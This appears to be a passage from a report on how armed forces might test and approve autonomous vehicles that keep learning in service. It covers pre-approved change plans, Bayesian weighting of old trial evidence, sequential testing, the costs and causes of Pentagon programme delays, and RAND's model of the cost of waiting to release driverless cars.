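| Reverting | If a check fails, or a crew reports that the vehicle refuses good ground, that penalty returns to the last value that passed. The server then checks the new combination. |

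Small changes take effect without a check, so testers must try them before approving the plan. If each of the eight penalties can be at the bottom, middle or top of its small range, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A simulator can replay all 1,000 journeys with each combination. A neural network with a million parameters would have 3^1,000,000 combinations, which is why the plan lets the vehicle learn only eight numbers.

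Now the vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and tries to raise the penalty for brown ground from 1.1 to 1.3. The penalty goes up to 1.2 at once and stays there until the vehicle returns to base. A 10-kilometre brown track scored 11 before the change and now scores 12, so the vehicle still chooses it over a 12.5-kilometre paved road. At 1.3 the track would score 13, and the vehicle would take the road.

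That night the server finds that the higher penalty would move 80 of the 1,000 stored journeys onto paved roads, which is over the limit of 50, so the penalty goes back to 1.1. In the simulated cases, the vehicle still drives into green branches because it has not learned to detect them. Engineers can use the recording to retrain its obstacle detection, but the plan does not cover that change, so the new version needs full testing. Under the plan, the mistaken change to the penalty is reversed within a day, but the improved obstacle detection is not available any sooner.

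Reverting a change here loses less of what the vehicle has learned than it would with a single large model. Each penalty is a separate number, so if the vehicle has also learned a better penalty for snow, the crew keeps it.

The outcome depends heavily on which journeys are stored. If they all came from a green forest, perhaps only eight would cross much brown ground, and the new penalty would pass easily. The rule about new regions is meant to catch this before the vehicle goes to a desert, but a forest can also turn brown in a dry summer, and the plan would have to cover that case in advance.

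### Small numbers, large effects

Critics of change plans point out that limiting a system's parameters does not necessarily limit its behaviour. Raising the penalty for brown ground from 1.24 to 1.26 switches the vehicle from the 10-kilometre track to the 12.5-kilometre road. The problem can be far worse in a neural network. If every input equals 1 and a million parameters each change by 0.001, the result moves by 1,000 when all the changes push it in the same direction.

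Designers can sometimes answer this with a proof. In the example plan every penalty lies between 1 and 1.5, so a route's score is never less than its length and never more than one and a half times its length. The vehicle picks the route with the lowest score. Therefore:

length of chosen route ≤ its score ≤ score of shortest route ≤ 1.5 × length of shortest route

Whatever the vehicle learns, it will never choose a route more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest one available. If the shortest route is 10 kilometres, the vehicle will choose one no longer than 15. The proof holds for every combination of penalties, including those nobody tested, but it covers only distance. The vehicle could still choose a short route that leads into an ambush.

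Engineers seldom have such a proof for a large neural network, but they can limit what the system does, as the plan does by counting how many journeys move onto paved roads. They can also add a monitor that blocks certain actions during operation. Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that testers cannot support broad claims about agentic systems, but that once the methods mature, they may be able to support narrower ones, such as a claim about a bounded mission.

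A vehicle that may adjust only eight penalties is easier to approve in advance than one that can retrain its vision, but it can also learn much less. Approval in advance therefore favours modest learning, and will be of little help to an army that needs its vehicles to recognise a new kind of mine within a day.

### Many permitted changes

A series of acceptable changes can produce an unacceptable system. Suppose a vehicle completes 95 per cent of its journeys, and each new version is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last. After 20 updates, the rate could fall to 75 per cent without any update breaking the rule. The FDA's double comparison also compares each version with the original, which would stop the decline as soon as the total loss exceeded the margin.

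Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, US law requires the company to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, companies could compare each new device with an older one that had already changed since the FDA reviewed it.

Permitted changes can also interact, and two that are harmless separately may cause trouble together. Ten optional changes allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of a device. The FDA therefore has good reason to want few changes in a plan and an assessment of their combined effect. Devices that adapt locally need more care, because a company may have many of those versions in use at once.

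Repeated testing can also let a bad change through. If a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and a vehicle produces one bad version a night for 20 nights, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This assumes that the results are independent, and reusing the same journeys every night would change the odds. A plan can limit the number of attempts and keep some journeys in reserve, but somebody has to collect new ones as the reserve runs out.

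### Who checks that the maker keeps to the plan

A plan still requires oversight, because someone has to check whether the company followed it. The FDA leaves most of the checking to the company, which must produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its records. Officials therefore do not examine each permitted change before it reaches patients. A significant change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the agency may seize it or seek a court order.

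Setting the limits early makes dishonesty harder. With the 737 MAX, people had to judge whether a larger movement of the tail was important. If an approved plan had set a maximum of 0.6 degrees, an inspector would only have had to compare the reported movement with that limit, though Boeing would still have needed to report the movement correctly.

The checks can also go wrong. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787. Engineers had built a test for misaligned transponder data into the software that corrects such errors. They set no standard for the new routine and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often the errors occurred or how long recovery took. For the same reason, a server that approves changes every night needs to be tested too.

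Defence has organisations that could do some of this work. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, bodies that oversee the safety of weapons, lasers and software already act much like certifiers, but their work is poorly integrated with development and other testing. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, expects that autonomous systems may need approval from several authorities, such as those for safety, cybersecurity, effectiveness and reliability. If each had to approve every learned change, the delays would return. The authorities could avoid this by agreeing on one plan at the start and sharing the results of its checks.

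Independent inspectors could then examine a sample. Suppose 10 vehicles in a fleet of 200 have changed in ways their plan doesn't allow. Inspectors who check 20 at random would miss all 10 about a third of the time, so they would need a larger sample, or regular inspections, for any change that could kill someone.

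## How much test evidence survives a change

Inspectors can check whether a vehicle has kept to its plan, but that does not tell them how often it will fail. Testers estimate the failure rate by running trials, and each trial is evidence about the version tested. The three views on handling changes differ in how much of that evidence carries over to the next version. Testers can use statistics to calculate how many trials each view requires, and how wrong the estimate may be if the change made failures more likely.

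### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose an army wants a supply vehicle to fail on fewer than one trip in 1,000. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes one trip is 1 − p, and the chance that it completes n trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a vehicle right at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

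The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, n is exactly 2,995 trips, or about 3,000. If the vehicle completes them all without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trips.

The 95 per cent figure means that at most one in 20 unacceptable vehicles would pass the test. It is not the chance that a vehicle which has passed is acceptable, since that also depends on how many of the vehicles tested are unacceptable.

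The software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes far more trials. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it does no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses this figure for comparison.

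If every update resets the count to zero, twelve updates a year require 36,000 trips, or nearly 100 a day. A vehicle that changed every night would need 3,000 trips each day before it could start work.

Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a record of safe use counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so they think the old record is only a little less relevant after such a change, though it is hard to decide how much less.

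The formula also assumes that the trips resemble real use, that they are independent (the result of one does not affect the next), and that the vehicle stays the same throughout. A vehicle that learns during the test violates the last two assumptions, because what happens on trip 40 changes how it drives on trip 41. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result of an assessment.

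### Giving old trials a weight

Statisticians analysing medical trials often want to use results from an earlier, similar study without trusting them completely. One tool for this is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how probable each possible failure rate is. The analyst then multiplies each rate's probability by the likelihood, the chance of seeing the actual results if that rate were true. If x is the failure rate, the likelihood of 3,000 trips without a failure is (1 − x)³⁰⁰⁰. With a power prior, the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a, a weight between 0 and 1. For the supply vehicle this gives (1 − x)³⁰⁰⁰ᵃ, the likelihood of 3,000 × a trips without a failure. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of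 1 counts them fully, as if they came from the current study.

With a weight of 0.5, the 3,000 old trips count as 1,500, so the new version needs about 1,500 of its own. The table shows this calculation for a year of twelve updates, assuming that the evidence for each version adds up to 3,000 trips and that the testers discount this total again at the next update. The last column shows what happens if an update makes the new version fail once in 500 trips, twice as often as the limit allows.

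| Weight of old trials | New trials per update | New trials per year | Chance that the harmful version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 36,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 18,000 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 3,600 | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

People who want every change tested before use give earlier test evidence a weight of 0. Those who want to field changes quickly act as if the weight were close to 1, and rely on reports from the field to correct any mistakes. Officials who approve a range of changes in advance are in effect giving earlier evidence a high weight for changes inside the range and a low weight for the rest.

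Counting old trials reduces the new testing needed, but it makes a harmful change easier to miss. With a weight of 0.9, the harmful version has a 55 per cent chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of completing its 300 new trips without a failure. The testers would then report 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trips, when it actually fails once in 500. Nine tenths of their evidence would come from the vehicle as it was before the change. The calculation is the same whether the change was harmful or harmless, so whether the conclusion is sound depends on the weight. Testers cannot use the old trials to set that weight, because those trials took place before the change.

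The new trials can help a little, because an analyst can treat the weight on the old results as unknown and estimate it from how well the old and new results agree. But *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a common family of statistical models, the estimated weight goes to zero as data accumulate if the two sets differ at all, and does not settle at one even if they agree fully. Rare failures pose a more basic problem. A version that fails once in 10,000 trips has a 97 per cent chance of completing 300 trips without a failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance, so a clean record over 300 trips is weak evidence of which version the testers have.

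Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, calculates the weight that gives the best predictions on average. Let N be the number of old trials and D a measure of how differently the two versions behave on each trial (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When the only unknown is a single failure rate, the best weight is:

a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

Multiplied by N, this can never exceed 1/(2D), so any difference between the versions limits how much the old trials are worth. If the old version got stuck on 5 per cent of its journeys and the new one gets stuck on 10 per cent, D is about 0.0167 and the limit is about 30. Whether there were three thousand old journeys or three million, they are worth about 30 new ones.

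To use the formula, testers need to know how much the versions differ, which is what they hoped to find out. Reznik suggests estimating the difference from the spread among several earlier studies, and shows that a rough estimate is good enough. A test office with records of fifty updates could see how much each one changed the failure rate and use that to set the weight for the next. The estimate would suit routine updates better than unusual ones. The formula also treats optimistic and pessimistic errors alike, although testers have good reason to fear optimistic ones more.

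The method allows a separate weight for each set of old test data, so testers could keep the radio tests at 1, give the braking tests 0.8 and discard the tests of route choice. They would have to justify each weight, but an argument about brakes is easier to check than one about the whole vehicle.

With dynamic learning, test results lose value even without an update. If a vehicle makes 100 trips a day and each day of learning reduces the weight of all its earlier trips by a tenth, its evidence can never be worth more than 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 trips, however long it runs. Raising that limit to 3,000 at the same rate of learning would take 300 trips a day.

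The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored work on a related problem, how to combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests. The researchers used Bayesian methods and developed software to help testers do this, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Those tests differ mainly in their setting and purpose. Combining results from before and after a learned change is harder, because what changed may be unknown.

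### When testers think the new version is better

Engineers usually change a system to improve it, and that intention is some evidence too. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others have used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much it can support. The assessor states a few beliefs rather than a complete prior, then calculates the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

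Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to an old system and its replacement. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The worst case puts all the doubt where it does most harm. There is a 10 per cent chance that the new system is worse and a separate 1 per cent chance that the old one was bad. In either case, the new system might fail every time. That leaves 89 per cent for a failure rate of 0.001:

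0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 ≈ 0.11

Before any tests, then, the assessor has to allow for a failure probability of one in nine per demand. Ten successful tests reduce this to 0.005, because a system that always fails would have failed them, and after 1,000 successful tests it is close to 0.001. Further tests cannot take it below 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that.

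The calculation assumes that the demands are independent and represent real use, and that the new system passes every test. It covers only a single replacement, with both systems fixed.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.00008 after 10,000 successful tests, while the worst case is 0.00014. The new system could still be only slightly better than a mediocre old one, and such a system can pass many tests.

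*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives a larger-scale example for driverless cars. The makers want 95 per cent confidence that their car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. They start out 90 per cent sure that version A is a hundred times safer than human drivers, so 69 million miles without a fatality are enough. When they release version B, they need no new miles if they are certain it is no worse than A, about 19 million if they are 99 per cent sure, and about 170 million if they are 80 per cent sure.

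So one percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the testing needed. At 80 per cent, version B needs more miles than A did, because the makers' strong initial belief was about A and supports B only through a doubtful comparison.

A learned change makes that confidence hard to justify. Engineers who fix a fault can explain why the new version should be better, though fixes sometimes add faults of their own. If a vehicle adjusts its own model, the best evidence for the change is a record of earlier adjustments. The zero-failure formula applies to that record too. If testers have checked 100 similar adjustments and found none harmful, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent do harm. To get below 1 per cent, they need to check 299 and find none harmful. Each check must also be thorough enough to detect the harm, so building the record takes a lot of testing.

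People can be wrong about improvements for reasons that no record would reveal. Littlewood and colleagues mention the guidance platform that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new environment would be no more demanding. The first Ariane 5 destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996.

A very good record for the old version, A, can even increase the number of trials that the new version, B, needs. Salako and colleagues explain that the stated beliefs allow A to be almost perfect while B is just over the limit. The longer A runs without a failure, the better that possibility fits the evidence. Assessors who find it absurd have to say what rules it out. A limit on how much worse a change can make the system would do so, which is one reason to set such limits in advance.

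*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same method when the surroundings change but the vehicle does not. A car has driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, and its assessors are 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. The winter record then replaces about 120 summer scenarios, much as if each winter scenario had a weight of 0.12. This weight is far below the 0.5 in the earlier example, even though the vehicle was the same and the assessors had weather and traffic data to support their belief.

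Bishop and colleagues have also used this kind of inference to plan a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how the makers start with limited use, calculate a cautious forecast of safe operation over a short period ahead, and extend use as the record of safe operation grows. This approach suits the view that armed forces should field systems quickly. But if the vehicle learns during the release, part of the evidence for the next stage comes from an earlier version of it.

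### Stopping early and starting again

Testers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive. In sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, they decide after every trial whether to accept the system, reject it or keep testing.

For the supply vehicle, testers might compare a good version that fails once in 10,000 trips with a bad one that fails once in 1,000. After each trip, they calculate how likely the results so far would be with the bad version, divided by how likely they would be with the good one. Each completed trip lowers this ratio by about 0.09 per cent, and each failure multiplies it by ten. If they accept the vehicle when the ratio falls to 1/19 and reject it when the ratio reaches 19, the chances of accepting a bad version and of rejecting a good one are each about 5 per cent.

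If there are no failures, testers accept the vehicle after about 3,270 trips, slightly more than under the simple formula. One failure raises this to about 5,830. Two failures within about the first 1,850 trips lead to rejection. A very bad version that fails once in 100 trips would typically be rejected after about 200. Most of the trials saved by sequential testing are therefore on bad versions, which helps a team that produces many candidates and expects to discard most of them.

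The ratio combines all the trips as if the vehicle had not changed between them. If a vehicle drives well for 3,000 trips and then learns a habit that makes it fail on one trip in 500, it still has a 58 per cent chance of completing the last 270 trips and passing. Conversely, failures that an improving vehicle has since learned to avoid still count against it. Testers could give less weight to earlier trips, but they would again need to choose the weight.

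Restarting the test count after a failure can be too lenient, even though it seems cautious. Salako and Muhammad discuss a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright. To be about 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands, a tester with no initial preference among failure rates needs 4,602 successful demands. If the program fails once and is repaired, a tester who resets the count needs another 4,602. Littlewood and Wright instead keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume that the repair made no difference. This raises the total to 9,229, leaving at least 4,627 demands to run even if the failure came on the last planned demand.

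The same reasoning applies to a vehicle that has an accident and then adjusts itself. Unless its owners have evidence that the adjustment dealt with the cause, the cautious assumption is that the vehicle is as likely to have an accident as before, even though they may say that an earlier version had the accident.

Caution can also greatly increase the amount of testing required. When Salako and Muhammad replace the tester's complete prior with a rough outline of it and assume the worst case, the number of failure-free demands required rises from 4,602 to 46,861.

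### Curves of improvement

Reliability growth curves are another way to use results from several versions. Engineers plot failures over time as they find and repair faults, then fit a curve and extend it. In a common model, the total number of failures grows as a power of operating time. If a fleet has had 40 failures after 1,000 hours and 80 after 4,000, the total doubles whenever the hours quadruple. At 4,000 hours the fleet is failing about once every 100 hours, and the model predicts one failure every 200 hours by 16,000 hours.

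The 2019 paper *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* fits such models to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from a test car's automated driving. Waymo updated its software during those months, so the trend reflects more than one version.

A growth curve uses evidence that the simple formula would discard at each update. It helps managers plan, for example by showing whether a system is likely to reach its target this year or in five years, but it is weaker evidence that the latest version is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability may not improve steadily, and concludes that each new version still needs some road testing.

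In ordinary development, engineers remove the faults they find, which gives some reason to expect improvement. A vehicle that learns in service may instead lose old abilities as it gains new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and its average failure rate can hide the loss. For example, a vehicle might make 99 trips in 100 on empty roads and one through a crowd. At first it fails on 2 per cent of the empty-road trips and 1 per cent of the crowd trips. After a month of learning, it fails on 1 per cent of the empty-road trips and 30 per cent of the crowd trips. Its overall failure rate has fallen from about 2.0 to 1.3 per cent, so the curve shows an improvement.

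Separate curves for roads and crowds would show the problem, but a fleet that rarely encounters crowds collects little data on them. This may be why the Department of Defense's advice on dynamic learning omits growth curves.

### Testing the way a system learns

All these methods try to carry evidence from one version to the next. Testers can instead test the learning process itself, by keeping its rules fixed, running it many times and examining the systems that result. The evidence then still applies after a system adjusts in the field, because the testers have already sampled outcomes of that kind.

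For the supply vehicle, the test could go as follows:

1. Testers define a bad outcome, such as a vehicle that refuses an empty brown track or drives into a branch that is not brown.
2. They take a copy of the vehicle's software as it will be at delivery and put it through a simulated 90 days of service, with terrain, weather, loads and enemy actions drawn at random from what they expect in real use. The copy learns all the way through.
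3. At the end they freeze the copy and run the tests for bad outcomes.
4. They repeat this from the beginning with a fresh copy and a new random 90 days.

Each run is one learning history, and the zero-failure formula applies to histories as it does to trips. If 5 per cent of histories had a bad outcome, the chance of 59 in a row without one would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. Fifty-nine histories without a bad outcome therefore show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent have one, provided the histories are independent and resemble real use. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one bad outcome, they need 93 histories for the same claim.

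Five per cent may be too many, since in a fleet of 200 vehicles it would mean ten with a dangerous habit. To show that fewer than 1 per cent develop such a habit, testers need 299 histories, and to show that fewer than one in 1,000 do, they need about 3,000. Each history covers a whole period of service, so testers will have to run nearly all of them in simulators.

The number of histories also doesn't include the work of examining the system each one produces. A few staged cases may be enough to show whether a vehicle avoids brown ground. But if a bad outcome means failing more than once in 1,000 trips, each of the 59 systems needs its own 3,000 trips, or 177,000 in all. The method takes much less work for harmful habits that testers can describe and provoke than for a small general decline.

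The weakest point is that the histories may not resemble real use. If all the branches in a simulator are brown, it may produce 59 vehicles that avoid brown ground, and testers may not notice the fault if the simulator has no open brown land. An enemy can also arrange experiences that the testers never thought to include. Histories from a forest are weak evidence of what a vehicle will learn in a desert, so testers need new histories when vehicles move to new surroundings.

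A test of 90 simulated days also provides no evidence about the hundredth day, when a slow change may have gone further. The owners could return every vehicle to its delivered state after 90 days, which would erase what it has learned, or the testers could simulate longer periods.

The method works best if each vehicle learns alone. If 200 vehicles pool what they learn every night, they all share one history. The testers would then have to simulate the whole fleet 59 times, and a 5 per cent chance of a bad outcome would be a 5 per cent chance of losing the use of every vehicle at once.

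## What testing costs and what waiting costs

An army can use statistics to estimate how much it would learn from a trial. Whether the trial is worth running also depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and what the troops lose while they wait. Supporters of faster fielding often blame testing for late weapons, and the Pentagon's own reviews of late programmes provide a way to check this claim.

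### Why weapon programmes run late

Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), examined 67 major programmes that had run badly late or far over budget in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011). In 56, tests revealed that the system did not perform well enough. In eight, problems running the tests, such as an unavailable range or faulty instruments, contributed to the delay. One programme, an Army command system, was late only because its test had to wait a year, as the unit due to carry it out had deployed.

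DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a larger review of 115 programmes that ran between six months and 15 years late. Most were delayed for several reasons. Problems with funding, scheduling or management affected 72, and problems with manufacturing, software or integration affected 61. The tables in DOT&E's draft *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018) show a similar pattern for the Army.

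| Review | Programmes | Tests found a problem that needed fixing | Trouble with running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 67 | 56 (84%) | 8 (12%) |
| 2014 | 115 | 87 (76%) | 26 (23%) |
| 2017 draft, Army only | 39 | 31 (79%) | 4 (10%) |

DOT&E concludes that fixing faults, not testing, delays programmes. For example, developmental tests of the Spider, a remote-controlled networked landmine, concentrated on its technical requirements, but soldiers could not operate and maintain it in operational tests. The Army changed the software and the training, and Spider passed in November 2012, seven years late. Earlier tests with ordinary soldiers might have saved some of those years.

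This is better evidence of what caused the delays than of whether the tests were worth them. Without the tests, many of these programmes would have met their deadlines but delivered faulty systems to the troops. Whether that would have been worse than the delays depends on how much each fault mattered in combat, which the reviews do not estimate.

The reviews also measure lateness against a programme's own schedule. If a manager plans a year of testing and the testing takes a year, the delay is zero, even though the troops have waited a year. The reviews therefore show that tests seldom overrun because of problems with the testing itself, not that testing takes little time. DOT&E also had an interest in the result. It studied only programmes that ran late, so the counts cannot show whether tests find fewer faults in programmes that finish on time.

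Some of the conclusions are less certain than they appear. DOT&E wrote in 2014 that trouble with running tests was never the only cause of a delay. Gilmore had blamed the Army command system's delay on its test alone, but the 2014 tables list a second cause, so the difference may lie in how the office classified the delay. DOT&E also used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each cause separately, to see what made delays longer. Longer delays were most clearly linked to manufacturing, software and integration problems, with a p-value of 0.001. A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed. The p-value was 0.11 for faults found in operational tests, just above the 0.10 that DOT&E used as a guide, and above 0.30 for trouble with running tests.

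Testing sometimes delays a programme directly. According to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (2014), it delayed 16 of 43 late Navy programmes, often because a ship, a target or the system itself was unavailable. In the other services and agencies, it delayed only 10 of 72 late programmes. Testers of the THAAD missile-defence system had to wait because engineers could not build practice targets fast enough. A system that needs new trials after every change would compete for ships, ranges and targets far more often.

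### Disputes over tests

GAO, which does not run the tests itself, reached similar conclusions. According to its *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and military officials named 42 that had serious disputes with it. GAO studied ten of the most significant disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, and that only three had large effects on cost or schedule.

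One of the three concerned the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off an explosive charge in the water near the ship to see whether its systems would survive the shock. The test could delay the ship's deployment by one to six months. The Navy wanted to test the next carrier instead. That would have delayed any discoveries by five to seven years, while shipyards built more carriers to the same design. The Navy eventually tested the *Ford* in 2021, before its first deployment.

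Another dispute shows how expensive a single test can be. DOT&E wanted to fire anti-ship missiles at a new destroyer's defences, which is too dangerous with a crew on board, so it asked for an unmanned test ship. Early estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.

Military officials also complained that DOT&E took too long to approve test plans, and that its senior officials sometimes rejected plans their own staff had accepted. DOT&E approved 620 test documents in those five years and formally rejected 14, but these counts do not measure how long each approval took.

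Some of the delay comes from procedure. Air Force test staff told GAO that programmes traditionally did not receive findings until officials had signed the test report. An engineer could wait weeks to learn of a fault that a tester had already seen. Sharing results on the day of the test would save this time without cutting any trials.

In the same 2025 report, GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because programmes often start with optimistic plans that tests reveal to be unrealistic. For example, the managers of the Precision Guidance Kit, which steers artillery shells by GPS, allowed 18 months for development, a schedule that the official in charge of approving it acknowledged was aggressive. In tests in 2009 and 2010, the kit worked 63 per cent of the time, short of the planned 87 per cent. Full production began more than five years late.

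Newer programmes have the same problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of 40 programmes on a fast route for prototypes and early fielding began with immature technology. It puts the average time from the start of a major programme to its first delivered capability at over 12 years, only part of which is testing. In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* repeated the 12-year average and criticised how the armed forces set requirements and manage groups of programmes, problems that cutting tests would do little to fix.

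### How much testing costs

In 78 programmes Gilmore reviewed, operational testing added an average of 0.65 per cent to the cost of acquiring the system. Only seven spent more than 1.5 per cent. The percentage was higher when the whole programme was cheap, or when each test used up an expensive item such as a missile. These figures exclude developmental testing and any value troops would have gained from having the system earlier. Programmes pay for operational testing late in development, when they have little money left, so managers may find the cost hard to bear even though it is a small share of the total.

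Faults found late cost much more to fix. In the 2014 review, operational tests exposed problems in 49 of the 115 programmes, usually after engineers had settled the design. DOT&E has also reported about two significant new problems per programme in early operational tests, which come before the main operational test, and it wants to find faults then because they are easier to fix. It cites a Pentagon estimate that the department spent $58 billion over two decades on programmes it later cancelled. Earlier tests could have saved only part of this, since many programmes end for other reasons, but even 5 per cent would be $2.9 billion.

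Testers can also get more information from each trial. DOT&E points out that recording a continuous measure, such as distance or time, instead of only success or failure can cut the size of a test by half or more. In a test of a Navy helicopter's targeting system, the average result met the requirement, but the Navy learned from a closer analysis of the same data, without another flight, that the system failed badly in some conditions.

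These studies mostly cover new missiles, radios, ships and aircraft that go through one main operational test before full production. None of the causes they count is a system that changed itself after release. The 0.65 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied to a system that needs repeated tests. For a $1 billion programme, one full test at that rate would cost $6.5 million, and repeating it for monthly updates over ten years would cost $780 million. Most updates would need much less than a full test, but people disagree about how much less.

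The closest case in DOT&E's reviews is the Patriot air-defence system. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three allied airmen. The Army has since changed the software to deal with problems found in tests and in that war, and has tested each major release with soldiers. But people wrote those releases, which came years apart.

### What waiting for safer cars might cost

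The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from road safety. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares two policies for selling driverless cars in the United States.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
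| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures, with different rates of adoption and improvement. RAND reports that waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term in any of them, although in some the totals were similar. RAND explains that users supply their own assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, so the model is not a forecast.

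By a rough calculation, about seven tenths of the difference of 520,000 lives arises after 2040, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but many more people already own one under early release. The calculation assumes that road deaths would otherwise stay constant, and that the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line to 80 per cent and then stops. On these assumptions, early release would prevent as many deaths by 2070 as 21 years with no road deaths, and late release as many as 10.8 such years. The ratio of the two, 1.94, is close to RAND's 1.90.

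RAND's result depends heavily on how slowly people replace their cars. An army that can send new software to all its vehicles overnight loses only about a month's benefit by waiting a month. RAND's reasoning applies better to a fleet of new vehicles that a factory will take ten years to build.

A common objection is that nobody could know in 2020 that a car was 10 per cent safer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that a fleet of test cars might need tens or even hundreds of years of driving to demonstrate its safety record. But in this model, overestimating the safety of the first cars does little damage. If they were 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and still reached 90 per cent safer by 2035, the 21 years would fall only to 20.8, because few people would own one in the dangerous years.

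That answer assumes the public would tolerate the early crashes. Kalra warns that a backlash could halt the industry, and suggests releasing the cars when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. If late release carries no risk of a backlash that ends the industry, then by RAND's two totals early release saves more lives on average, unless it has more than a 47 per cent chance of ending the industry before the cars have saved anyone. A smaller setback, such as a ten-year ban, would have to be more likely than that to change the answer.

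A technology can also reduce total risk while transferring some of it to other people, as Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Suppose a driverless supply vehicle reduces deaths among its crews from 10 a year to 4 but raises deaths among passers-by from 2 to 5. Total deaths fall from 12 to 9, but the passers-by are worse off and never agreed to the exchange. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, therefore treats a lower total as only the starting point.

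Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this, said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work, and had the full report peer reviewed.

### How quickly weapons lose their advantage in Ukraine

An enemy changes during a test, unlike human drivers, who do not try to become more dangerous while a regulator tests a safer car. Some of the best evidence of how quickly an enemy changes comes from Ukraine.

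In written testimony to Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, said that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. He said this fell to about 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt estimated that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

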